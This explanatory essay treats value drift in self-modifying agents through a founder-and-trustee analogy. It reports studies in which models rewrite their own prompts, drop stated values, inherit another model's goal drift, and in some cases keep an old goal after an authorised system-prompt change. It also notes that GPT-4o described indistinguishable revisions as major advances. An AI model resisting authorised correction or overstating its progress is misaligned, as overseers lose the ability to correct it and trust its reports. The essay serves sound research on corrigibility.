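The loss from choice errors grows because of discounting. Seen from step 1, a loss of 100 that starts at step 918 is worth slightly less than 0.01. An agent with a 0.01 margin of error may therefore hand over to a version of itself that will waste everything from step 918 onwards. The trustee would make the same mistake if he appointed a line of deputies who were excellent for centuries and ruinous afterwards. The error would be tiny when he made it, and someone else would be making the decisions by the time it became large. With heavier discounting, this can happen sooner. If γ = 0.9, the whole attainable value is 10, and the agent could lose all of it by step 67.

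An agent with a utility error can overrate a bad option and underrate a good one by 0.01 each, so it can lose 0.02 at each step, or 2 in total. But it never hands over to a version that is worse by its own slightly wrong standard, so the error in that standard stays the same and the loss does not grow. Tětek and colleagues found that errors about the environment or the discount factor also do not get worse over time.

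However, a utility error of 0.01 is larger than a choice error of 0.01, because it can recur at every step, while the choice error is 0.01 out of a total of 100. This is why the utility error has the higher limit for the first 528 steps. Keeping the utility error to 0.01 is also demanding, because it must be that small for every outcome. The railway agent that rated a crash at 1 instead of 0 was wrong about only one outcome, but its error was 1.

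Tětek and colleagues stress that these limits are worst cases, which an actual agent need not reach. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without restriction and that nobody outside corrects it. The deterioration matters only to someone who cares about the distant future for its own sake. If the founder really cared so little about later centuries, she would lose at most 0.01 by her own reckoning. The danger arises when she cares about the tenth century as much as the first, but the trustee discounts the tenth only to keep his planning manageable.

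### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Researchers can observe small versions of this process in language models. A model's behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation. An experimenter can let the model rewrite its own system prompt.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had six models revise their own prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Each model had nine runs, normally of up to 20 rounds. In three runs the model had no assigned goal, in three it had to make itself happier, and in three it had to make itself better.

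Stroganov then audited a sample of revisions from the runs aimed at improvement. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which answer. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same with the answers in reverse order.

| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
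|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | not audited | not audited | not audited |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept revising for 101 rounds in one run that Stroganov deliberately extended. It described its revisions as major advances, but the judge could not reliably tell the answers apart. GPT-5.1 more often made its answers worse, partly because its prompts grew long and its answers wordy. Most of the two Claude models' wins came from the first revision, when the old prompt was still empty.

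Models wrote 631 notes about their revisions and never considered in them that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Noise can become drift when an agent mistakes a lucky test result for progress and adopts the change, because the random error is then part of the version that makes the next change.

The values the models wrote down were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a prompt of eight words. These counts measure only stated values, which may differ from how a model behaves. A model may go on helping people after it deletes the word "helpful", because its training made it helpful, or mislead them while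 its prompt still includes the word "honest". The audit measured the quality of answers but not the values behind them.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, measured results instead of wording. They gave coding agents short statements of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. On a problem from a programming contest, agents told to prefer bold changes averaged 571,927 points, while those told to reuse proven approaches averaged 511,544.

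In a follow-up, the agents could rewrite their values in every session. The bold agents then averaged 557,242 and the cautious ones 536,851. Across all six versions, including one with no values and one with irrelevant text, the gap between the best and worst averages shrank to about a third of its former size.

These scores do not show that the agents' values converged. According to a preliminary reading by Liang and colleagues, the statements grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task, so technical notes may just have obscured the old values. The scores also do not show whether the changes were legitimate. The cautious agents may have corrected a mistake if the designers wanted caution only because they thought it would produce good programs, but the change may have been a loss if the designers wanted caution for its own sake. The follow-up covered one task,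 with ten runs for each version.

### What remains after a change has been undone

A founder who notices an unwelcome change can order the trustee to go back to the old instructions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether going back to old instructions restores an AI agent's old behaviour. The agent started with a written self-description that included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

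A second model scored the agent's answers to five risky workplace problems for how strongly they showed the quick, decisive style. The average was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This is a behavioural result with more than one possible explanation. The agent may have kept a disposition it had acquired, or it may have been giving its users the quick answers they had asked for. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because no agent kept the original description throughout while collecting the same memories.

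Tallam ran a larger pilot with two models from different companies and measured how much the wording or meaning of the answers changed, without using a model as judge. Answers after the reversal were again far from the original ones. But the memories in this pilot were 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit, and Tallam concedes that the change may have come just from adding text to what the model reads. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that an old identity persists. There is a stronger case for the practical warning that restoring the trustee's written instructions may not be enough if he still works from notes he made under the altered ones.

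An agent can also take over somebody else's notes. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The models had instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to protect the environment instead. When the whole budget was in stocks, the drift score was the share invested against the instructions. Over 30 steps, only the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably.

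The researchers then gave the other models GPT-4o-mini's record after it had drifted and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a harder test with a longer history and a change of goal partway through, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

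Most models followed their instructions more closely in a simulated emergency room, where they were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. They were under pressure to treat the sickest first, so many people would think better of an agent that drifted. The experiment measures obedience to instructions, not the quality of the agent's values. It also covers only two simulations with a simple choice between opposing goals, and only models released in 2025 or earlier.

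### Safeguards and the good changes they block

A safeguard against bad changes can also stop good ones, which Nora Ammann counts as a failure too. Under her criterion of self-determination, a safeguard should be judged partly by whether people can still redirect the process. A trustee can obstruct them without forbidding anything. If he shows each successor only the kinds of building she already likes, she may never see a kind that would have changed her mind.

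**Fixed reference copies.** The founder can keep a sealed copy of her values and have the trustee return to it every January. Liang and colleagues did something similar in their main experiments, restoring the original values and safety rules before each session. This keeps small errors from compounding. With the figures used earlier, restoring the original agent every hundred steps would keep its worst-case loss below 0.03 instead of letting it rise to 100, provided the agent was again within 0.01 of the best choice each time.

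The copy must cover everything that guides the trustee, including the notes he works from. Even a complete copy cannot fix what its words mean, so successors with different tastes may read "a lively square" differently from the founder.

A fixed copy blocks every legitimate change that nobody has written into it. The founder can allow more of these changes by sealing only her fundamental aims. The merchant could then give up the harbour after reading the survey, because his wish for it rested on a belief about trade. The toll-keeper could turn against the toll if the copy includes fairness. But the copy would still block a discovery like the bookkeeper's love of nursing, which gave her a new aim that did not follow from her old ones.

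**Periodic checks against an earlier standard.** An auditor can use old values to judge new ones, as Stroganov's audit did with older prompts, rather than restore the old values. The standard must not change along with the values being judged. If the auditor compared each year's values only with the previous year's and objected when agreement fell below 0.98, the typical random turn considered earlier, with an agreement of 0.99, would pass every year, however large the total drift became.

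If the auditor compares each year's values with the founder's and requires agreement of at least 0.9, expected agreement falls below that limit in the eleventh year. From then on, he objects to any further move away from her values, even if there is a good reason. Like the test of earlier approval, this blocks the changes whose merits are hardest to recognize by an old standard.

The auditor's errors matter too. If he misjudges one revision in ten, he will reject a tenth of the good ones. Taking the majority of three independent judgements would reduce this to 2.8%. The founder can also have a failed check trigger an inquiry instead of a veto. The successors could then give their reasons, and the trustee could investigate whether anyone had manipulated the successors.

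**Slow revision rules.** The founder has already considered making her successors vote twice before selling the meadow. She could also limit how far their values may move the town in a year. If the weights the trustee acts on could turn by at most one degree a year, steady drift would take 90 years instead of about 11 to make the town worthless to her. But the town would still end up in the same place if nobody objected in that time.

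Slow rules delay or block legitimate changes that are large and urgent. If the townspeople became convinced one winter that children should not work in the mill, the limit might force them to tolerate some child labour for years. The founder could let them stop any practice at once but start new ones only slowly. But then successors with corrupted values could stop schooling just as quickly.

**Outside correction.** All the other safeguards fail if the trustee who applies them has gone wrong, so the founder may want to give someone else the power to amend the trustee's instructions, overrule him or dismiss him. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to accept such correction. Tětek and colleagues leave it out of their model, describe it as far from solved for powerful AI systems, and see their results as a reason to research it further.

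Keeping an agent correctable may conflict with keeping its values stable. Menon and colleagues point out that agents prone to drift can give in to pressure to do harm, but that such agents also have difficulty carrying out a long deception because they cannot stick to a goal for long. A more steadfast agent would not have this difficulty and might also be harder to correct.

One of their tests suggests that an agent can be both steady and correctable, at least in a simple setting. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed its system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. GPT-5.1 was therefore among the models that resisted inherited drift and also accepted an authorised change, while Qwen3-235B did neither. The founder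 needs a trustee who follows an amendment that her successors have properly passed, but ignores flattery and his predecessor's bad habits.

Outside correction blocks legitimate changes when the corrector doesn't see their merit. A trustee who has learned over thirty years that the founder's housing rules hurt the poor may lose his post for saying so. Outside correction also makes the town depend on the correctors' values. If the successors have drifted, they may remove a trustee who is still faithful to the founder's values. If a trustee has drifted and his newsletter has shaped the successors' views, they may not notice the change.

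### How drift can end in lock-in

Giving up safeguards to avoid these costs might not keep the town open to later improvements. If its values can change freely, its residents could come to want to make their current values permanent.

Suppose that the successors have the power to impose a charter nobody can amend, and that each year there is a 1% chance they come to want one. A generation that does not want such a charter leaves the next free to adopt it, but once it is adopted, no later generation can undo it. The probability of adoption within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and over a long enough period adoption is almost certain.

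The charter would preserve whatever values happened to prevail that year. If the successors' agreement with the founder falls by an average of 1% a year until then, the expected agreement at lock-in is about 0.5, and the town would be worth about 10 of a possible 20 to her from then on. Those values would last because they happened to include a desire for permanence, not because anyone had chosen them for their merits.

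The argument depends on lock-in being possible. People have usually found ways around their ancestors' charters, and a town whose charters never lasted more than a generation would keep drifting. But a trustee who lived indefinitely and preserved his goals, as Omohundro expected of advanced AI systems, could make a charter last much longer, so drift would continue until it produced such a trustee.

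The founder can try to prevent this by fixing very little. She could let her successors amend everything except one clause, which forbids them to make anything else permanent. This would protect their ability to correct both her mistakes and their own, though their values could still drift. It would also block at least one kind of legitimate change. If the town abolished slavery, its people might have excellent reasons to make the ban permanent, and her clause would not let them.
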